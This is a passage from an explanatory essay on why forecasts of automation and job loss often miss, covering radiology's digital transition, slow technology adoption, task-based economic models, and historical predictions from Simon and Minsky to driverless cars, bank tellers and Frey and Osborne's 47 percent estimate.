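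Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent, mainly because doctors ordered more scans per visit. They had reserved whole-body CT for exceptional trauma cases, but it became a common choice once results came faster. After a 98 percent gain in productivity on CT, keeping the same number of radiologists busy takes almost twice as many CT scans. Use grew by about that much in seven big American health systems, where CT scanning of adults rose by 11.6 percent a year from 2000 to 2006, nearly doubling.

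It is harder to show that digital images caused the growth, because scanners were also improving. The best evidence that they did comes from comparing hospitals. When the Veterans Affairs hospital in Baltimore gave up film in the mid-1990s, scans per inpatient day rose by 82 percent, compared with 38 percent at a similar hospital in Philadelphia that kept film and 11 percent across all veterans' hospitals.

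The results were less clear in a later English study, *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)* (Collin, Reeves and colleagues, 2008), which compared one hospital trust that introduced PACS in 2001–02 with three that did not. The odds of a CT scan at an outpatient appointment rose by 89 percent relative to the other trusts, while the odds of one during an inpatient stay fell by 17 percent. But outpatient CT also rose steeply at one of the trusts without PACS, so Collin and colleagues doubted that PACS was the cause.

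Hospitals also differed in how much time they saved. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* reports a large gain at Massachusetts General Hospital and no visible effect at New York University's medical center. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study quantifies report turnaround and productivity improvements under PACS* describes another hospital, where the average wait for a plain X-ray report fell from 6.8 days to five and the radiology staff grew from 32 to 37.

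The growth in scans did not last. According to AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates*, the number of scans per 1,000 Medicare enrollees rose from 3,873 in 2003 to 4,422 in 2008, then fell to 3,410 in 2016. Among privately insured people aged 45 to 64, it fell from 2,175 in 2008 to 1,979 in 2016. CT was the only type of scan whose use was rising again by the end of that period.

The productivity gains then began to hurt radiologists looking for work. They fell from first in 2003 to eighteenth in 2012 on a recruiting firm's list of the most sought-after specialists. In an article summarized by Health Imaging, the radiologists David Levin and Vijay Rao blame falling scan volumes and payments, colleagues who worked longer hours and retired later, and technology such as PACS. "When each radiologist is more productive, you need fewer," one radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging. At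 a 2013 session covered in AuntMinnie's *How many radiology trainees are enough?*, the moderator called the job market depressed and said the era of double-digit growth was over.

Even so, the slump was mild. AuntMinnie's *Survey shows stable radiology job market* reports that the American College of Radiology's survey of hiring plans predicted a net gain of more than 1,500 jobs in 2013, and that the survey's organizer expected a job for every resident who finished training. The episode supports the formula, since radiologists did well while the number of scans grew about as fast as productivity, and their prospects worsened when the number of scans stopped growing.

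### Slow adoption

A technology can also leave jobs unchanged for a long time because employers have not yet reorganized work around it. The best-known account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, about electric power in factories. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

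Factories had to be redesigned before electricity could greatly raise their productivity. A steam-driven factory ran its machines from one engine through a system of shafts and belts, and owners built several floors close around the shafts. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Owners needed new plants and engineers who knew how to design them, and they had to wait until the old buildings wore out. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

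Much AI in radiology is added to an unchanged workflow, as factories first connected a large electric motor to their old shafts. A program marks a finding or moves a scan up the queue, and a radiologist still opens every scan and writes every report. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) offers a model of why this yields little. The gain from automating one step depends on whether software can also do the neighboring steps, so that a firm can hand over the whole run at once. Gains therefore stay small until the software is good enough for a longer run of steps, and then arrive quickly. This fits the British departments that use AI to interpret images and see no effect on workload. It also implies that programs able to read a whole examination and draft the report could matter much more than additional programs for single findings.

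The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in general in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products as separate stages, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organizations and institutions change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and the largest economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Rapid progress in model capabilities, such as that of 2026, does not refute this, because their claim is about the later stages.

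Automation can be slow even when a single firm controls its whole business. Inventors had built mechanical telephone switches in the 1880s, but AT&T, the American telephone company, began to replace its operators, once more than half its workforce, only in the late 1910s, and the process went on for decades. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, find that call switching was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did. The company had built its other operations around the operators and could not remove them without changing those operations too. A hospital's billing, its liability insurance and the routine of the doctors who order scans depend on a radiologist's signed report in much the same way.

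Adoption can also be fast. American clinics took up computer-aided detection for mammograms within a few years, because Medicare paid them to use it and they had to change almost nothing. The radiologist still read the film and signed the report. Software that reports alone requires changes to payment, reading and signing. How much an organization has to change seems to predict the speed of adoption better than how good the technology is.

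### The tasks left to people

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that production can depend on several essential tasks, so that doing one badly ruins the whole product. He named the idea after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In radiology, a clear explanation of a scan is useless if the radiologist missed the tumor. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

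An example with invented numbers shows how a tool can improve the result even if it does a task worse than the person who did it before. A radiologist has nine hours for three essential tasks: choosing the scan, reading it and explaining the result to the treating doctor. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the three qualities multiplied together. Three hours on each gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If software does the reading at a quality of only 2, the radiologist can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other tasks, and the value rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 40.5.

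Suppose that software later reads and chooses scans at a quality of 3, matching the radiologist's earlier work. The radiologist now spends all nine hours explaining results, and the value is 3 × 3 × 9 = 81. Software would have to explain results at a quality above 9 to be worth using for that task too, three times what the radiologist achieved when the day was divided among all three tasks. Automating the other two tasks has therefore made explaining results more valuable and harder to automate.

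Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise when a job is partly automated. They also conclude that exposure indices, which estimate how much of an occupation AI could do by adding up its tasks one at a time, will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. Firms may adopt several tools together, since automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, connects the theory to a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job "then everyone does the 10 percent". Gans thinks this can happen, giving the example of a radiologist who spends less time on routine triage and more on difficult diagnoses that combine many kinds of evidence. But it depends on employers wanting the extra quality. In the example above, with software reading as well as the radiologist, a hospital satisfied with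 the old value of 27 could get it in six hours instead of nine, and employ a third fewer radiologists. So even in the weakest-link model, keeping the jobs requires growing demand, whether for better work or for more scans.

The remaining tasks also need not go to radiologists. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a doctor who diagnoses patients and then must know how to treat them, a skill they call payoff judgment. Suppose a correct treatment is worth 100 and a wrong one minus 50, and software raises the accuracy of the diagnosis from 80 to 95 percent. The expected value of treating rises from 70 to 92.5. A doctor who knows a suitable treatment nine times out of ten gains about 20 from the software, and one who knows it three times out of ten gains about 7. Better diagnosis is generally worth more to people with better judgment. In a hospital,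 the treating doctor usually chooses the treatment, so much of the gain could go to surgeons and oncologists rather than radiologists.

Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect of automation depends on which part of a job it removes. When it removes the routine part, the rest demands more expertise, so wages can rise while employment falls. When it removes the expert part, more people can do what is left, so employment can rise while wages fall. Reading scans is the part of radiology that takes longest to learn. If software did it well, hospitals might give some of the remaining work to technologists or other doctors, and radiologists could lose pay even if total work grew. Gans also imagines a hospital splitting the old job between a senior clinician who advises colleagues and a specialist who monitors the software.

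### Where the protection ends

All of these arguments assume that people keep some essential task. If software does every task, including the reading, the formula gives zero labor however many scans doctors order. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the approach to full automation. As automation nears completion, the number of jobs that people fill and total labor income collapse together, so average pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or even rise. High pay for the remaining radiologists would therefore be poor evidence that the profession was safe. Gans adds that once full automation becomes credible, an employer can threaten to use it, which weakens workers' bargaining position even while their work is still valuable.

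A rival explanation for why radiologists have kept their jobs is that the law requires them. *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* lists regulatory protection among the services that tests of AI do not measure, and disputes that radiology is a good guide to other occupations. Gans argues nearly the opposite, that because radiology looked more exposed to AI than most jobs, its survival should make people more confident about the others. That inference is weak if radiologists have a protection that most workers, such as programmers, lack, like the need for a physician's signature before the work can be paid for.

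Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that the model of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete, because the radiology workforce kept growing even though nobody had identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. Narayanan also suspects that people find the model plausible mainly for jobs they do not know well. The claim that no such task had been identified was too strong, since later that year radiologists far outscored the best chatbot on the difficult cases of Radiology's Last Exam. But the suspicion is reasonable. Taking responsibility for a report is among the most important things a radiologist does, and it takes no time, so a study of how radiologists spend their time would miss it.

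### What each model would have predicted in 2016

The argument that adoption is slow would have given the most accurate forecast. Someone who had read David's paper in 2016 would have expected very few hospitals to let software report scans alone by 2021 or 2026, and the first certificate for doing so in breast screening came only weeks before the later date. They could not have predicted from the argument whether the number of radiologists would rise or fall.

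The task model would have ruled out Hinton's conclusion for hospital radiologists. The Vancouver study, published three years before his prediction, implies that a perfect image reader could remove at most 36 percent of their work if volume stayed constant. The limit would have been much higher for remote readers.

Kremer's idea was also available, although Gans and Goldfarb had not yet applied it to AI. It would have suggested that radiologists' pay would rise as software took over routine reading. Pay did rise, but the shortage of radiologists is a better explanation, because software has taken over so little of that work.

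The demand model would have been the easiest to misuse in 2016. Radiology's switch from film to digital suggested that faster reading would lead to more scans, but the latest figures showed that Medicare scans had been falling for eight years. A careful economist who assumed that the number of scans would stay flat and that software would halve reading time would have forecast 18 percent fewer hospital radiologists. That forecast would have been much closer than Hinton's, but still wrong, because the number of radiologists rose.

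## Historical cases of predicted displacement

Several earlier forecasts about machines and work are famous, usually as jokes, and people often misquote them. The original forecasts, like Hinton's in 2016, included claims about capability, adoption and employment, and those claims seldom all failed.

### Herbert Simon's ten years and twenty years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of artificial intelligence research, and Simon later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In a 1957 talk that they wrote together, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs,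 or of statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

By 1967 the predictions about chess, theorems and psychology had clearly failed, and the one about music was too vague to judge. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction came true at about the same time if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s algebra problem that a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996, and few people now doubt that computers can prove important theorems. The prediction about psychology never came true.

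Simon had little evidence and admitted it, warning the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One could tell a letter A from an O, one proved theorems in logic, and one played a fair game of checkers. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes that some early researchers believed chess contained the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered it would be close to mastering everything else. This belief made the evidence look stronger. But Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hinton made a similar mistake by treating one skill, reading images, as a radiologist's whole job.

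When the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that his four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That is a fair defense of the direction of two of the predictions, but not of their dates.

Simon's better-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser found it in an essay from 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, and the forecast failed badly as a prediction of capability because machines still could not do most human work by then.

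People who quote Simon's sentence about what machines would be able to do "technologically" rarely quote the next one, about what would happen "economically". He expected people to keep working because of comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better in absolute terms.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 60 invoices or repair 3 pumps, and a person can process 6 invoices or repair 2 pumps. The machine is faster at both. But in the time each takes to repair one pump, the machine could process 20 invoices and the person only 3. The firm therefore does best by giving the invoices to the machine and the pumps to the person. The person may still be paid poorly, because the firm will not pay more for an hour of their work than it would cost to run a machine for the 40 minutes it needs to repair the same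 two pumps.

Simon expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face. He also thought they would spend less time on an organization's daily work and more on maintaining the systems that did it. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois judged that the essay's predictions about the workplace of 1985 "hold up remarkably well". He also expects people to crowd into the tasks for which evolution equipped them, such as exercising judgment in ambiguous situations and moving through the physical world. Simon's fairly good forecast about employment appeared in the same 1960 paragraph as his failed prediction about what machines would be able to do, but only the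 failed prediction became famous.

The mathematician and former codebreaker I. J. Good is a better example of a forecaster whose date kept moving. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, and the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

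### The statement attributed to Marvin Minsky

On November 20, 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". He said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and that a few months later it would be a genius. No such machine existed by the end of 1978.

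Minsky denied saying it. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that many quotations in the article were imaginary or wholly out of context. Darrach described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour while it looked into each room for a block to push, but according to Raphael, the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. The historian Daniel Crevier writes that the robot could barely manage a straight corridor. The article also misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

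Minsky may still have said something of the sort, and Muehlhauser could not find a surviving copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, after the whole field had spent a decade becoming more cautious, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was.

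It is safer to judge Minsky by what he published. In a 1967 book, he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s with the problem far from solved. His published forecast was still vaguer and much less far-fetched than the forecast of three to eight years that people still quote.

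### Driverless cars

From about 2015, companies developing driverless cars made many public promises with dates. These promises are easier to check because the people making them were usually running the projects.

| Forecast | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Tesla's cars needed constant supervision by a driver |
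| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016: a fully autonomous car without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride-hailing | 2021 | No such car in service |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016: autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | People drove nearly every ride, and Lyft sold its self-driving division |
| Waymo, March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo had fewer than 1,000 cars |
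| Musk, April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year | 2020 | None |

Musk's first forecast was about capability, while his 2019 forecast and those of Zimmer and Waymo were about adoption. Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025, which was far off.

The technology did better than the table suggests. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the weather is sunny and the roads are wide. This was within the period that most of the promises covered. The forecasts failed because forecasters expected cars that could drive almost anywhere, or expected the service to spread quickly from one suburb to the whole country.

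Progress was also uneven. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company and one of Waymo's main rivals, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work.

By late 2026 Waymo's service was large but still well short of the company's promises. The investment-research firm Sacra reported that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and made more than 500,000 trips a week as of November 4. That is about 71,000 trips a day, or 7 percent of the million a day that Waymo had described in 2018. Its fleet was a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars it had planned, and each car made about 18 trips a day, compared with the 50 implied by the 2018 figures.

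Waymo's robotaxi service is also concentrated in a few places. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 US cities at the end of October. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 in early September, after the service opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and others counted 13 metropolitan areas then. Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio or Denver. So a little over half the fleet was in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

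California's regulator publishes the most reliable numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April, because rides had fallen over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Between July and September, the cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Staff remotely helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides, so the service still needs people, though far fewer than one per car.

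Driverless cars are not yet common enough to show how they will affect drivers' jobs. Waymo provides 71,000 of the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make each day, a tiny fraction of one percent. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Uber offered driverless cars in seven cities in August and planned to offer them in up to 15 by the end of the year. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wants the rollout to be slower and more deliberate than that of AI, to avoid a backlash. The business also loses money. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, although Hong notes that the division includes other companies. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, so they evidently expect it to grow a great deal, and they may be right.

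### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Driverless cars also helped inspire the most widely quoted estimate of how many jobs computers might take. In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published a working paper, *The Future of Employment*, that put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of computerization.

To reach the figure, Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to mark 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, based on job descriptions and assuming the technology of the day and enough data. They then trained a statistical model on those 70 answers, using nine measures of how much an occupation depends on things computers did badly, such as persuading people, caring for them, thinking of original ideas, or working with one's hands in a cramped space. The model assigned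 a probability of automation to each of 702 occupations, including the original 70. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 70 percent high risk and added up the workers in those occupations.

"The Future of Employment" (2013), by Frey and Osborne, put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation, meaning that they were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". The horizon is loose, roughly 2023 to 2033, and it is doubtful that this counts as a dated forecast. Frey and Osborne said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would be automated, since that depends on wages, regulation and public resistance, so the figure is a forecast of what technology could do. Newspapers and consultants commonly repeated it as a claim that nearly half of jobs would disappear within twenty years.

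Frey and Osborne's estimate looks very poor so far as an employment forecast. The United States had about 136 million payroll jobs in 2013 and more than 155 million ten years later. But the estimate as they wrote it is nearly impossible to score, because they gave no test for deciding whether an occupation has become automatable. Its record on single occupations is mixed. They put the probability of being automatable at 98 percent for bank tellers and 94 percent for accountants and auditors. The number of tellers has since fallen by roughly a third, while the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.1 million in 2013 to about 1.4 million in 2023.

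The main objection to the method is that it assumes everyone in an occupation does the same work. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of the tasks individual workers do. Frey and Osborne's model had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only about a quarter of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Allowing for such differences, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The gap between their figure and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent comes almost entirely from assessing workers' actual tasks instead of whole occupations, and neither estimate specifies when jobs would be automated.

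The model grouped radiologists with physicians and surgeons, whose probability of automation it put at 0.4 percent. Three years before Hinton's remark, the best-known study of automation had therefore placed radiologists among the safest workers in the country. That estimate was closer than Hinton's prediction to what happened to their employment, but its basis was poor, because the study had not considered radiologists' work separately from that of surgeons and family doctors.

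### Bank tellers and telephone operators

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The forecast that the machines would eliminate bank tellers has no single famous author, but it seemed natural because tellers mostly handed out cash and took deposits. It would have been right about capability and adoption, since the machines worked and the country had about 400,000 of them by 2010.

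The number of tellers nevertheless rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to the economist David Autor. The economist James Bessen, whose 2015 book *Learning by Doing* made the case well known, explains that ATMs made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43 percent more urban branches. Together, these changes would have left urban teller jobs at about 93 percent of their earlier number (0.65 × 1.43). Tellers also spent more of their time selling the bank's other services. Growth in demand can preserve a partly automated job, and here it was only just large enough to do so. Total American employment grew by about 40 percent between 1980 and 2010, so tellers' share of all jobs fell even as their number rose.

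The number of bank tellers fell after 2010, to roughly 350,000 by 2023, as customers started to bank on their phones and banks closed branches. Cash machines had replaced some of a teller's work, but phones removed much of the reason to visit a branch. Tellers are evidence that automation leaves employment intact only if the data after about 2010 are ignored. The later decline does not fully vindicate the pessimists either, because it took forty years and needed a different technology.

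Telephone operators are the clearer case of a job that automation removed. Connecting calls was nearly all of an operator's work, so little was left once a machine could do it. After explaining why AT&T was slow to adopt mechanical switching, Feigenbaum and Gross followed the workers in a later paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*. Early in the twentieth century, operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T replaced operators with machines in more than half of the national network, one city at a time, so the two economists could compare cities that had changed over with cities that had not.

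Mechanical switching eliminated most telephone operator jobs in a city soon after it arrived. A forecast of mass unemployment among young women would still have been wrong. Those who entered the labor market later were about as likely to have work as before, because growth in secretarial, restaurant and other service work made up the difference. Operators who were already in the job when the machines came did worse. Ten years later, they were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have no job.

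AT&T converted its last manual exchange in 1978, about ninety years after the first mechanical switches. The national number of telephone operators kept growing into the postwar decades because Americans made many more calls and long-distance calls needed operators for longer. Only a few thousand operators remain. Someone who predicted in 1890 that machines would replace operators within ten years would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the date by decades.

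### Forecasts that were too timid

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that technological prophecies are usually "far too conservative." He argued that people extend present trends in a straight line, so they predict faster trains but overlook airplanes, a mistake some very able people have made about their own fields.

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's Times. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London, was irritated by it, and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. The first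 reactor ran in Chicago in 1942, nine years after the speech, and in 1956 Britain opened a nuclear power station that fed the public grid.

Rutherford gave no date. Physicists in 1933 broke up nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right that this method would never supply power. The error was to treat it as the only possible method, when a neutron can split a nucleus and release more neutrons without an accelerator. According to some contemporary reports, he limited the remark to existing knowledge, and the historian John Jenkin argues that in private he took the possibility more seriously and mentioned it to a senior British official. The short version that survives may be harsher than his real opinion, as it was with Minsky.

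The second case is the driverless car. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard for computers. A driver takes in so much at once that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. In 2007 several driverless cars completed a Pentagon contest on mock city streets with other traffic, and in October 2010 Google announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human help.

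Like Rutherford, Levy and Murnane were right about the method they had in mind. Nobody wrote down all the rules of a left turn, because engineers could instead combine detailed maps and laser sensors with programs that learned from examples. Frey and Osborne cited this case in 2013 to show that earlier economists had underestimated computers, and gave taxi drivers and chauffeurs an 89 percent probability of being automatable. Many other forecasts about self-driving cars have so far looked too bold.

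These cases differ from the radiology forecast because Rutherford, Levy and Murnane were making claims about capability, which one invention was enough to refute. An optimistic forecast about adoption or employment can fail for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the invention. That may be why the best-known timid forecasts are about what is possible, while the best-known bold ones are so often about how ordinary life will change.

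### Why famous cases give no failure rate

These cases are weak evidence that bold forecasts about machines usually fail, because they are not a random sample. People remember a forecast when the outcome makes it funny or frightening, and they forget the dull ones that came true.

A made-up example shows how much selective memory can distort the record. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts, of which 80 come true and 20 fail. Writers later remember ten of the failures, because they make good stories, but only four of the successes. Of the remembered forecasts, 71 percent failed, although the true failure rate was 20 percent. Under other assumptions the bias could be smaller, or successes could be overrepresented in a field that celebrates accurate forecasters. We cannot tell from the remembered cases alone which assumptions are right.

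Even deliberate collections of early AI forecasts can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the entries in one such collection came from three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. More cautious forecasts from the same years as Simon's and Minsky's are easy to find but rarely quoted. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider passed on an estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, and added that the 15 years in which people and computers would work as partners might turn out to be 10 or 500. In 1963 Shannon expected little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. At a panel in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs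 responded to Minsky's bets about what computers would eventually do by asking how long one would have to wait.

Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, might well have believed them. After more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks, the same person would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. He made that guess knowing how things turned out, and he says he can't be confident about it. But it suggests that the famous forecasts may not have been typical of opinion at the time.

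Forecasts also get distorted in retelling. People repeated Simon's sentence without the paragraph about comparative advantage, and Frey and Osborne's estimate without its "unspecified number of years". Life attributed to Minsky a deadline that he denied setting, and Rutherford's remark probably lost a qualification. In all four cases the version that spread was bolder or blunter than the original, so scoring the famous versions partly measures how journalists reported the forecasts.

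Whether a forecast counts as a failure also depends on when it is scored. In 1990, Simon and Newell's chess forecast was 23 years overdue and had plainly failed. In 1997 the event they predicted happened, thirty years late. Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day is a failure now, and by the 2030s it may look delayed, or it may not. Until a predicted event happens, there is no way to tell whether the forecast is late or wrong, so a list of failed forecasts drawn up today will contain both kinds.

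Lateness still matters, because a student choosing a career or a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs the date to be roughly right. For them, a forecast that comes true thirty years late is wrong. If forecasts are judged only on whether the predicted change ever happens, no optimistic forecast can fail, because there is always more time. A usable failure rate therefore requires forecasts with deadlines, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

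## Studies that scored collections of old forecasts

Retrospective scoring means collecting old forecasts by a fixed rule and checking each against what happened. Researchers choose the documents, ideally without knowing how the forecasts in them turned out, and extract every claim clear enough to check, so that they count unremarkable successes as well as famous failures. They then decide what counts as the predicted event and how early or late it may come. Several researchers have done this since the 1970s, and the share of forecasts they scored as correct ranges from 10 to 76 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the scoring rules, which also affect how Hinton's prediction scores.

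### Two early collections

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, a generous standard because it counts changes that were still incomplete in the 1970s. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it. If that still holds, Hinton's knowledge of neural networks was a weaker reason to trust his forecast than it seemed, and Eliot Siegel's knowledge of radiology was a weak reason to trust the opposite forecast.

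Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, and that predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Hinton's forecast fits the second finding, since his claim about reading scans has held up better than his claim about jobs.

The best-known collection of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of eight experts to judge the list. The panel rated each forecast from 1 to 5, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant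 a good one that had come true, a 3 meant one that had not happened yet, and a 4 or 5 meant one that was wrong or absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

This is a strict test, because a forecast failed even if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. About 45 of the 100 passed. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The judges agreed most about precise forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

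About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, while no other field did better than about half. Albright's explanation is that computing power had been rising and its cost falling steadily for years before 1967, so Kahn and Wiener could extend a trend they could already see. They had no such trend to extend when forecasting hibernation.

### Overconfidence

Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a bigger problem than their score, since getting 45 of 100 claims right over 33 years is not obviously a bad result. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true.

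That is hard to believe of a list that includes human hibernation. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener thought only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. Even then, they should have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes. But the book also has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener treated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If the second list was less likely than the first, every item on the first list should have had a probability above 83 percent.

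Some overconfidence is normal. Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they were 90 percent sure, they were right 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse. Readers can detect poor calibration in their list of 100 forecasts, but not in a single forecast like Hinton's "completely obvious" one.

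### The 30 percent rule

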